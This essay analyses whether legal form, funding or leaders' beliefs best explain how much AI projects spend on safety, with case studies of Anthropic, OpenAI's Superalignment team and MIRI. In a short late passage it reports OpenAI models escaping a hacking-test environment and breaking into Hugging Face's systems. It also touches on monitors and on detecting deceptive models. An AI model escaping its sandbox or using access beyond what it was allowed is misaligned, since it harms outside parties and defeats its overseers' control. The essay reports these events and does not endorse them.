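Few people can bring a case. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they are intended beneficiaries, so being part of humanity does not entitle anyone to sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit. Plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives Anthropic's value in June 2026 as $965 billion, which would make a 2 percent holding worth $19.3 billion. If Anthropic's shares were listed, a wealthy safety charity could afford the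 $2 million holding, though it would still have to satisfy the other conditions for shareholder lawsuits.

The law requires a report on the public benefit at least every two years. The company only has to send it to shareholders, and the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. Alder's board could set an objective of publishing ten safety papers a year, meet it, and report success while cutting the monitor's budget. A charter can also require the company to publish the report or obtain certification from an outside body.

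A company can also give up the status by amending its charter. According to lecture slides by Gadinis (2026), xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for only about a year before it became an ordinary company.

The form therefore does much more to permit safety spending than to require it. It gives directors who want to spend heavily on safety a clear answer to shareholders who object, but directors of ordinary companies already have most of that protection. For this reason, some scholars whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites consider the form nearly redundant. There has been very little public litigation over companies' stated purposes, so nobody can be sure how courts would treat a case about AI safety.

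Anthropic's trust is a better example of a legal structure that might matter, because it changes who appoints the directors. But it has its own enforcement problem. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Those shareholders might sue trustees for damaging the business, but would have little reason to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe release.

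### University and government projects

A university group has no shareholders and often no product, so nobody outside would profit if it spent less on safety. But its money usually comes as grants for particular work. If a grant pays for an agent but not for a monitor, the group may have no money left to build the monitor. Its researchers also gain from publishing before other groups do. The university's governing board could intervene, but it oversees hundreds of projects and is unlikely to examine one laboratory's off switch.

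A government could give safety staff powers that a company's board could not easily take away. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed experts about how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. Under her proposal, engineers and leaders could both trigger an emergency pause, and staff could take safety concerns to a channel required to record and resolve them. The people who estimated the risks would work separately from those who managed them.

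Warnings would also have to reach the top quickly. Her model is CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Government ownership does not guarantee any of these features. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and warns that a careless one could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would. The leaders of a government project might cut safety testing to save time, even if no one would profit financially.

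### Amoral drift

The main objection to the legal-form view is that people who want financial returns will push an organisation to pursue them, whatever its legal form. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift" and show how it can happen even when most shareholders have a conscience.

In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Staying clean is better for society, by $100 to $90. It means giving up $50 of profit to avoid $60 of damage, so a shareholder will vote for it if he cares more than five-sixths as much about a dollar of damage to others as about a dollar of profit. If most shareholders feel that way, the company stays clean and is worth $100.

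A bidder who cares only about money can offer $120 for the company and announce that, if he wins, he will buy out anyone who refused to sell, at a price that values the company at $110. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision almost certainly won't affect the result, so he feels little responsibility for the pollution and sells at the higher price. The bidder gets control, switches to the dirty method and makes a profit of $30. Nobody has the same incentive to reverse the change, because a buyer who paid $150 for the dirty company and cleaned it up would lose $50.

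Hart and Zingales add that this kind of takeover has largely disappeared in the United States, because court decisions have made it hard to pay the remaining shareholders much less and companies' defences effectively force a bidder to win a vote first. They think some drift may persist because boards and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes shareholders who push companies towards environmental and social measures that may reduce market value, so shareholders do not always threaten a company's social aims.

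Founders can try to resist drift through the company's legal structure. They can keep shares with extra votes, stagger the directors' terms so that nobody can replace the whole board at once, or give control to a charitable foundation. They can also write the desired conduct into the charter, but Hart and Zingales doubt that this works well, because founders cannot describe every future decision in advance. Writing such a charter would be especially hard for an AI company, which would have to define a safe release for models not yet built. Hart and Zingales have similar doubts about benefit corporations. Courts already defer to boards on ordinary business decisions, and a broad social mission is harder to measure than profit.

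*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to companies that have already protected themselves from shareholders. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic left themselves exposed to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers whom the company cannot do without and who own a valuable share of its future profits. Start-ups pay them in equity because they are short of cash. An engineer on a salary alone gains little from a risky release and may lose her job if it fails. If she also holds shares that could make her rich, she has a stronger reason to favour the release. In February 2024 OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

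The chapter's main evidence is the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss him, but took him back within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which also supplied the company's computing power. This shows that a board can hold every formal power and still lose to employees who can leave. It is weaker evidence that money motivated the employees, since they may simply have thought the board was wrong. The chapter describes its own account as partly speculative. Large customers can exert similar pressure without owning shares, because they can buy elsewhere.

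One possible remedy is to pay employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. But such awards usually run for about three years, and some dangers from today's research may not appear for decades. Safety is also hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great influence over pay. Another remedy is to borrow money on terms that penalise drift from the mission. With one proposed kind of bond, the company repays nothing if it meets its social goals. With another, the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which makes everyone else's shares worth less. The company could use the borrowed money to pay staff in cash, but it would have to find lenders willing to accept low returns, and few such lenders can supply the sums that frontier AI requires.

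### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these structures argue that a purpose can partly replace oversight by shareholders, who are supposed to stop managers from running a company for their own benefit. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 essay in the Columbia Law Review that uses Anthropic as its opening example, argues that a strong purpose can also keep managers honest and give employees a common aim. If so, a company can reduce its shareholders' power without becoming badly run. Employees who joined because of the purpose might also use their power to defend a safety budget, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the superstakeholder argument.

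The essay points to businesses controlled by charitable foundations, such as the brewer Carlsberg. Denmark has roughly 1,400 such foundations. They account for 5 to 10 percent of its economic activity, and the companies they control make up more than 70 percent of its stock market's value. According to research the essay cites, foundation-owned companies perform about as well as investor-owned ones. This is good evidence that a company can compete for decades without giving investors control, but it isn't evidence about safety, and a brewer doesn't need to raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with its competitors. The essay also gives much of the credit to purpose, so its argument works best for projects whose staff already believe in the mission.

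Some critics worry that the structures are too strong. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who warn that unelected directors can override investors' interests. If they can, legal form has considerable power over what a company does, but it would protect safety only if the directors wanted it to.

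### Studies of public benefit corporations

Researchers have compared public benefit corporations with other companies on governance and fundraising rather than AI safety. Dammann collected the charters of all 19 public benefit corporations that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, leaving out shell companies that had yet to make an acquisition. He had the financial data to find matches for 17 of them, and he compared each with 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years, 340 in all.

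Only four of the 19 required a supermajority vote to give up public benefit status. Of the other 15, 13 required one to change other parts of their charters, so they knew how to protect this status but did not. None made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. Nine had classes of shares with unequal votes, which can protect a mission as long as the founders who hold the extra votes support it.

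The public benefit corporations and the ordinary companies had similar boards and similar ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. These ratings are the study's closest measure of conduct, and there is no sign in them that legal form changes it. But the study had only 17 matched public benefit corporations, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

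Dammann himself is more hopeful. B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental records, had certified 12 of the 19 companies or their subsidiaries. Sixteen of the 19 had at least one sign of commitment: certification, unequal voting shares or supermajority rules. He also found that companies whose law firms had more experience with such listings were more likely to adopt protective charter provisions, so some weak charters may reflect inexperience rather than indifference. But certification describes a company's past record, and a company that already behaved well would find it easier to get.

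Chen and Mezzanotti studied a far larger sample, the more than 6,000 public benefit corporations registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. They found that 11.2 percent of start-ups with this form raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6 percent of typical Delaware start-ups. The gap remained when they controlled for industry, year of incorporation and headquarters state. Investors are therefore not avoiding the form, which counters the fear that a company must choose between a public purpose and outside capital. They did not measure whether the companies spent more on their stated purposes, and they note that nothing guarantees a public benefit corporation will be run differently.

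They attribute much of the difference to investors' preferences. Venture capital firms put more money into public benefit corporations after launching funds with social aims, and less into local ones after states limited public pension funds' ability to consider social and environmental factors. Among companies that both switched to the form and raised venture capital, nearly 80 percent of the switches came after the first investment. A safety-minded company might therefore use the form to attract investors who will tolerate a large safety budget. If the company then kept that budget, the investors' patience might explain this better than the directors' legal duties.

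## The view that money decides

A project's funding may explain its safety effort better than its legal form does, if patient investors protect a safety budget more than directors' legal duties do. People who hold this view disagree about whether money helps safety. Some think it makes safety possible, because a poor project cannot afford to test its system, hire specialists or wait. Others think it brings investors and deadlines that displace safety work.

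Alder, the careful project in the earlier example, delayed its launch by two months to rebuild its monitor. If its forty engineers cost $200,000 a year each, the delay costs about $1.3 million in salaries. That is about 1 percent of Alder's savings if it has $100 million in the bank, but two-thirds if it has $2 million. In the second case, its leaders might decide to launch with a monitor that they knew outsiders could get past. Some safety measures cost about the same for small and large projects. An outside test that costs $2 million takes a fifth of a $10 million budget but only 0.04 percent of a $5 billion budget. On this account, projects with little money skip precautions that they would take if they could pay for them. Economists have studied this possibility more closely in airlines than in AI.

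The opposite claim starts from what a project must promise to become rich. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's registration statement, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The cash would cover about a sixth of those commitments, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors, who mostly want better models. Assuming the payments fell evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $13 billion during a delay as long as Alder's. A pause would cost it much less than that because it could keep selling its existing models, but it could not stop selling for long.

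Commercial success also makes safety work more expensive. A chip that runs a safety experiment cannot serve a customer at the same time. If customers will pay twice as much for an hour on that chip as they did last year, the same experiment costs the company twice as much in lost sales.

Investors do not always get control in return for their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company of the founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. These investors cannot order a cut in safety spending, but they can decline to invest again, and a company with $800 billion of commitments has to take that into account.

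### Safety level and safety share

If a $10 million project spends 30 percent of its budget on safety and a $5 billion project spends 2 percent, the first spends $3 million and the second $100 million. The richer project spends a fifteenth as large a share of its budget on safety, but about 33 times as much money. People can therefore accurately cite the same two projects as evidence that money enables safety, using the $100 million, or that it crowds safety out, using the 2 percent.

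The amount spent on safety matters most for research that anyone can use. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year including equipment, the rich project can employ 200 and the poor one six. A method that the 200 discover and publish will help other developers, whatever share of the project's budget goes to safety.

The share of its budget that a project spends on safety is a better guide to its priorities than the amount. The share also gives a rough idea of whether the safeguards are keeping up with the system. A $5 billion project probably builds a more capable system than a $10 million project and probably has more users, so it has more to guard against. The $100 million it spends on safety could be far too little, while $3 million could be plenty for a program that restarts crashed servers. Neither the share nor the amount shows whether a project spends enough, because that depends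 on what its system might do.

A donor with $1 million to give also has reason to look at the share of a project's budget that goes to safety. If each project spent the gift as it spends the rest of its money, the poor project would put $300,000 into safety and the rich one $20,000. The donor could restrict the gift to safety work, but this would not raise the project's total safety spending if the project cut its own by the same amount.

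Both measures are biased as tests of whether money makes a project more careful. A budget 500 times as large will produce a higher safety level even if the people in charge care much less, so the level makes rich projects look more careful than they are. The share makes them look less careful than they are, because fixed costs such as the $2 million test take up a smaller fraction of a larger budget. A fair test would compare what each project does about the same danger, and some rich companies get low grades on that comparison.

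### Work that needs frontier models

Rich projects have another advantage if the most useful safety research requires the most capable models. In a research agenda for its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) repeats its long-held view that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems. For example, a weak model may be unable to deceive a tester, so researchers with only weak models cannot check whether their methods catch a model that is good at deception. Some experiments also require retraining a model or examining its internal workings, which a customer who rents access usually cannot do. On this view, a project that cannot afford to build a frontier model can study the most serious dangers only with the permission of a project that can.

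Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it helps to justify building such models. The argument also covers only part of safety work. Alder's engineers could put an off switch out of their agent's reach without a frontier model, and Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training. Rich companies can also share access to their models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. An evaluator from a small charity could then study a model that the charity could not afford to build.

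A project with customers also has more sources of computing power for safety. Gan models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research. If the company moves chips to safety research from customers, it reaches each new level of capability on the same date as before. If it moves them from capability research, stronger models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also exposes the world to the dangers of each level for longer.

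Gan finds that the best source of chips for safety work depends on how much customers stand to gain once the company finishes developing its most capable models. If they would gain a great deal, the company should take chips only from customers, because slowing capability research would delay those gains. If they would gain less, it should take some from capability research too. In the baseline case, if development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety early on lowers it to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance further by less than about one percentage point.

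Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger, so these percentages rest on assumptions. It still matters whether the chips for safety research come from AI development or from serving customers. A nonprofit without customers can take them only from development, so every chip it moves to safety slows its own progress. A company with a large business can expand safety research without falling behind its competitors by making its customers wait longer for answers.

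### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI, already one of the best-funded AI companies, made the best-known promise about safety resources. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of getting AI systems much more intelligent than people to follow human intentions. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was in addition to its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

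The plan would have needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at enormous scale. OpenAI would test its methods by deliberately training models with bad goals and checking whether the methods detected them.

The wording left room for disagreement about how much computing power OpenAI owed and to which teams. In the announcement, OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work might count towards the 20 percent. It also gave no yearly schedule. According to Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), one person familiar with the team said that nobody ever told its members how to calculate the amount. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, the team might have expected 20 units every year, or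 20 units in total over four years. That total could have arrived as 5 units a year, or as 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth.

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others including chief technology officer Mira Murati took part in the decisions. A team member quoted by OODA Loop also said that the company often denied requests for a fraction of the promised amount.

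daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an 18-month investigation by the New Yorker, gives a later estimate of 1 to 2 percent of computing power for the team's allocation. That is far below an even schedule of 5 percent a year. The team already had experiments for which it wanted the chips, so the refusals make it hard to believe that OpenAI planned to leave most of the computing power until the fourth year. Such a schedule would still fit the estimate, and OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken its promise when the team came to an end after ten months. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

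Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said that it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the failed dismissal cannot fully explain it.

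In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Some of them may have continued similar work in their new jobs, so the end of the team does not prove that OpenAI reduced its safety effort by 25 people. But Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

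Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a reply on social media, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing the models then in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Kahn quotes nothing about the 20 percent from their reply.

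Most of the evidence about the team's allocation is anonymous, and people close to a disappointed team may describe the managers who refused its requests unfavourably. They also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms. Leike's statement under his own name supports the general complaint, but not any particular percentage.

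The shortage of chips cannot have come from a lack of money at OpenAI as a whole, because the company had the chips and gave them to other work. This is evidence against the idea that a project will take care of safety once it can afford to. It is weaker evidence that investors or deadlines displaced safety work, because Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models could have led them to the same decision in a company with no investors. The case also involves only one company and one team.

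Keeping the promise may also have required OpenAI to give up less than the refusals suggest. In Gan's model, if safety gets a constant share of computing power, a company loses little by committing to that share before it knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work would also have made its models more capable. The four-year period in OpenAI's announcement ends in July 2027.

### Recent figures on safety spending and staff

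OpenAI published another figure of 20 percent in August 2026, but it covers only monitoring and is not a safety budget. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add 2 percent to the total.

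The company also accepted some delay. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release, while its staff strengthened the defenses of its research systems and tested them with attacks. It put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. Two events had led to these delays. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

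OpenAI's wealth made these costs easier to bear, but it was also wealthy when it refused the Superalignment team's requests. The break-in and the test results explain the timing better than any change in its funding does. Both concerned dangers that were already visible, which fits Altman and Brockman's stated preference for working on existing models.

AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the July week when safety took about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes. The company also said that one monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another flags roughly 100,000 conversation records a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. A company that can pay for the computing power can run automatic checks on this scale, but human attention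 is evidently much scarcer.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes its finances in detail. Mowshowitz's ten main findings from it include the company's cash, cash flow and computing commitments, but no amount for safety. He also thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce them, because it wants to sound like a normal company. If his interpretation is right, the need to attract investors has affected how Anthropic describes its safety effort, but not necessarily the effort itself.

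Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute how many technical safety staff it has. Outsiders who want to compare the two companies have only a percentage of one company's research computing for a week and a percentage added to some of the other's work.

Small nonprofit developers have far less money than the large AI companies. A nonprofit with a budget of $10 million a year, for example, would spend about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spends. If the nonprofit devoted its entire budget to safety, Anthropic could match it with about 0.1 percent of its own. The nonprofit could hardly outspend the companies on safety, so any advantage would have to come from how it used its money, such as studying a danger that companies neglect or designing a small system thoroughly from the start.

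### The danger of partial funding

Even if money enables safety, a project does not necessarily become safer with every increase in funding. Suppose an unsafe version of a powerful AI costs $100 billion to build and a safe version costs $200 billion. A government whose AI budget is growing can afford the unsafe version first, and must then decide whether to wait until it can afford the safe one.

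The wait depends on how much safety adds to the cost and how fast the budget grows. If the safe version costs *k* times as much as the unsafe one and the budget grows by a fraction *g* each year, the wait in years is ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*).

| Extra cost of safety | Budget grows 10% a year | Budget doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 7.3 years | 1 year |

Yudkowsky's prediction that safety would take at most a tenth as much work as everything else belongs in the first row, where a sponsor has to wait a year at most. In the second row, a sponsor with a slowly growing budget has to hold back for longer than most governments stay in office, even though it may believe that whoever builds the first such machine will gain lasting power over everyone else. If several sponsors are in this position, all of them have to hold back. If each of five independently had a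 20 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67 percent.

An optimist can reply that the need for safeguards will be common knowledge by the time anyone can build such a machine. Serious sponsors would then refuse to fund an unsafe project, and reckless builders would have no money. If leaving out the safeguards meant certain death for everyone, including the sponsor, nobody would be tempted to leave them out.

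The reply depends on that certainty, which will be hard to obtain. Proving that one design is safe would not prove that every cheaper design is disastrous, which looks much harder to prove. A sponsor could accept that the expensive version is safe and still hope that the cheap one will turn out well. A sponsor might also want a machine that serves its builders to the detriment of others, so that the sponsor's idea of a good outcome differs from everyone else's. Even sponsors who intend to pay for every safeguard may make mistakes if they are hurrying to finish a week ahead of a rival.

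Extra money can therefore increase the danger before it reduces it. A grant that raises a project's budget from $80 billion to $120 billion lets it build the unsafe version. A second grant that raises the budget to $200 billion means that lack of money is no longer a reason to leave out the safeguards. The example assumes that a project buys safety as a single package at a known price, whereas real companies add safeguards gradually and can't be sure what a sufficient set would cost. A project that can already afford both versions may also be short of time rather than money, and a larger budget won't help it much if a rival is about to launch.

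A sponsor could reduce the danger by paying for safety first and refusing to pay for training until the monitor works and outsiders have tested it. Alder did something similar when it reserved a tenth of its computing power for safety tests before it trained anything. The sponsor's condition will hold only as long as the project cannot get the money for training from someone who does not require a monitor.

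## The view that belief decides

If a lack of money cannot explain why OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, managers' expectations of what the team would achieve with them might be a better explanation. On the view that belief decides, a project's leaders fund safety work when they expect it to change what happens, and neither an unusual legal form nor a large budget will make them fund work they think is pointless.

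Belief in the mission has three parts: AI can become dangerous, the project's own work may produce such AI, and safety work can change the outcome. Leaders who lack any one of these beliefs have little reason to pay for a safeguard like Alder's monitor. For example, a team that expects to build powerful AI but thinks capable agents always obey will see nothing to guard against.

A project that never expects to build powerful AI might still do safety research for those who will. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share its alignment results widely, and that making other companies' models safer was an important part of the work. But doing research for others only makes sense if they will use the results. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing useful results to some random AI project that was about to destroy the world.

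Leaders can also hold all three beliefs and still decide to wait. By 2013 the Singularity Institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its summary of the same conversation, MIRI (2014) reports that Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected that researchers would be best able to solve many of the hardest safety problems later, when more advanced AI could help them. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for them to have that time. Leaders who agreed with Karnofsky could be quite worried and still spend little on safety now.

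### Why effort peaks at middling confidence

Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 to a project, and doing serious safety work means giving up 10 in the same units. Three leaders accept those numbers but disagree about how likely a good outcome is.

| Leader | Chance of a good outcome without safety work | Chance with safety work | Value of the gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 98% | 99% | 1 | −9 |
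| Moderate | 30% | 70% | 40 | +30 |
| Pessimist | 1% | 2% | 1 | −9 |

Only the moderate should put effort into safety. The gain from safety work is the danger, multiplied by the share of it that the work removes and by the value of a good outcome. The optimist expects safety work to halve the danger, but only from 2 percent to 1 percent. The pessimist expects it to lower the danger from 99 percent to about 98 percent. The moderate expects it to lower the danger from 70 percent to 30 percent.

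The expected gain is also multiplied by the chance that the project will build powerful AI at all. If Alder's leaders share the moderate's numbers but give themselves only a one-in-ten chance of building such a system, their expected gain falls from 40 to 4. They would need at least a one-in-four chance for the work to be worth doing.

This makes the view awkward to test. The most and least worried leaders both spend nothing on safety, so a researcher who looked for a linear relationship between worry and spending might find none and wrongly conclude that belief made no difference.

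Real leaders are rarely so sure of their numbers. A leader who thought the optimist, the moderate and the pessimist equally likely to be right would still expect a gain of 14, more than the cost. The work would be worth doing even if the leader gave the moderate's numbers only a little over a 23 percent chance of being right. Doubt about how hard the problem is can therefore justify nearly as much work as confidence that it is moderately hard.

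The stakes matter even more. If a good outcome is worth 1,000, a gain of one percentage point is worth 10, just enough to justify the safety work. If it is worth 100,000, one point is worth 1,000 and all three leaders should do the work. Someone who thinks human survival depends on the result will use a very large number, so his belief about how tractable safety is will affect how much safety work he does, and of what kind, but not whether he does any. The pessimist would also look for a gain larger than one point. If a campaign to ban dangerous AI took the same resources and raised the chance of a good outcome from 1 to 4 percent, he should campaign instead. A company that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller number because, as Hanson argued, its owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

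### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic published reasoning close to this in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The paper said that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It then described three scenarios for how hard the problem might be.

In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and the remaining risks are mostly misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expected its safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario.

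Anthropic also planned to continue safety research if the problem turned out to be easy or insoluble. If it was easy, the research would make useful systems available sooner. If it was insoluble, failed safety methods would be evidence for halting AI development, and Anthropic said its job would then be to sound the alarm. The company wanted to find out which scenario it was in, but that may be difficult. A model that passes even very hard tests might be safe or might only be able to appear safe, so the best and worst cases could look alike until it was too late. Anthropic hoped that interpretability research would distinguish them. Some of its safety spending therefore goes toward learning how hard the problem is, which a leader who was certain of either extreme would not need to do.

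The essay fits Anthropic's conduct. The company lists several separate safety teams and spends a measurable share of its research computing on safety. But it also has an unusual legal structure and a great deal of money, so all three explanations predict a considerable effort, and its example does little to show which is right.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of the Superalignment team contains every part of mission belief. The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that it had no way of controlling such a system. Yet it called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem". It was optimistic because some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress had improved, and many of the problems could be studied in existing models. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems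 of alignment within four years, but said that success was not guaranteed.

Its plan to hand the research over to a roughly human-level AI also made the problem look more manageable, because the team itself would only have to align that first system. A leader who is pessimistic about the whole problem may have a more moderate view of that first step.

Leaders with these beliefs should have given the team plenty of computing power, but it got far less than the announcement had led it to expect. A defender of the belief view can point out that Sutskever and Leike, the team's own leaders, wrote the announcement, while other managers allocated the computing power. Those managers may have had more confidence in testing current models, as Altman and Brockman did. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a company's published beliefs may be those of only one department. To predict a safety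 budget from belief, one has to know beforehand whose belief controls it, because choosing the relevant believers after seeing the allocation would make the theory impossible to refute.

### How MIRI lost hope in technical work

MIRI is a more useful case because its beliefs changed while its legal form did not. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. They had a reason to hurry because they believed powerful AI was coming but did not believe it was dangerous. Yudkowsky dropped this assumption once he looked into the problem, and the institute made alignment its focus around 2003.

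He also came to expect safety to be harder. In 2001 he predicted that it would take at most a tenth as many hours as everything else in an AI project. By 2013, according to the Open Philanthropy transcript, he thought specifying how the AI should arrive at its goals was about 10 percent of the work on a friendly AI. The other 90 percent was building the rest of the system rigorously enough that those goals would survive as it improved itself.

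MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 turned to persuading governments and the public that the world should halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

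By then, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, but had gained some hope in politics. According to MIRI, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had said at the 2013 meeting that it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, and Yudkowsky had disagreed. Ten years later, after the release of ChatGPT and a widely read article by Yudkowsky in TIME, MIRI was surprised by how seriously policymakers and the public took its warnings. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. When the stakes are enormous, the pessimist in the worked example should likewise keep working, but on whatever is most likely to succeed.

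A shortage of money did not force MIRI's retreat from alignment research. MIRI (2024) dates the start of the retreat to late 2020 and 2021, soon after it had received major donations. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. Its spending fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, then recovered to about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026, MIRI (2025) projected about $8 million, more than in any year since 2019. This included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, now mostly on governance. It still supported what it called a small amount of technical alignment work. In June 2026, MIRI was promoting a sample treaty to halt frontier development (*Announcing*, 2026).

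MIRI's legal form stayed the same and its budget was fairly steady, so a change of belief is the most natural explanation for the change in its work. But this is only one organisation, and a failed research programme might have led its staff to try something else whatever they believed about the problem in general. MIRI also had no product to give up, whereas a company that became equally pessimistic would have to decide whether to stop building the systems whose revenue paid its staff.

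Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the update, she argued that research was still the institute's greater strength and that it could do more good with technical work on safety standards. A reader on an online forum thought the update's pessimism was premature. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and argued that their lack of success was therefore weak evidence that it could not be solved.

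### Leaders who see little danger or an easy solution

If belief decides, leaders who think the danger is small should run projects with minimal precautions. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. At stakes of 100, neither would have much reason to pay for safety work. But LeCun's opinion is a poor guide to Meta's safety budget, because he led research there but did not run the company, and he has since left to start his own.

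Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has rejected a different part of mission belief. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. A leader who does not expect anyone to build such a system has no reason to prepare for it. He may have changed his mind since the interview, which is more than two years old.

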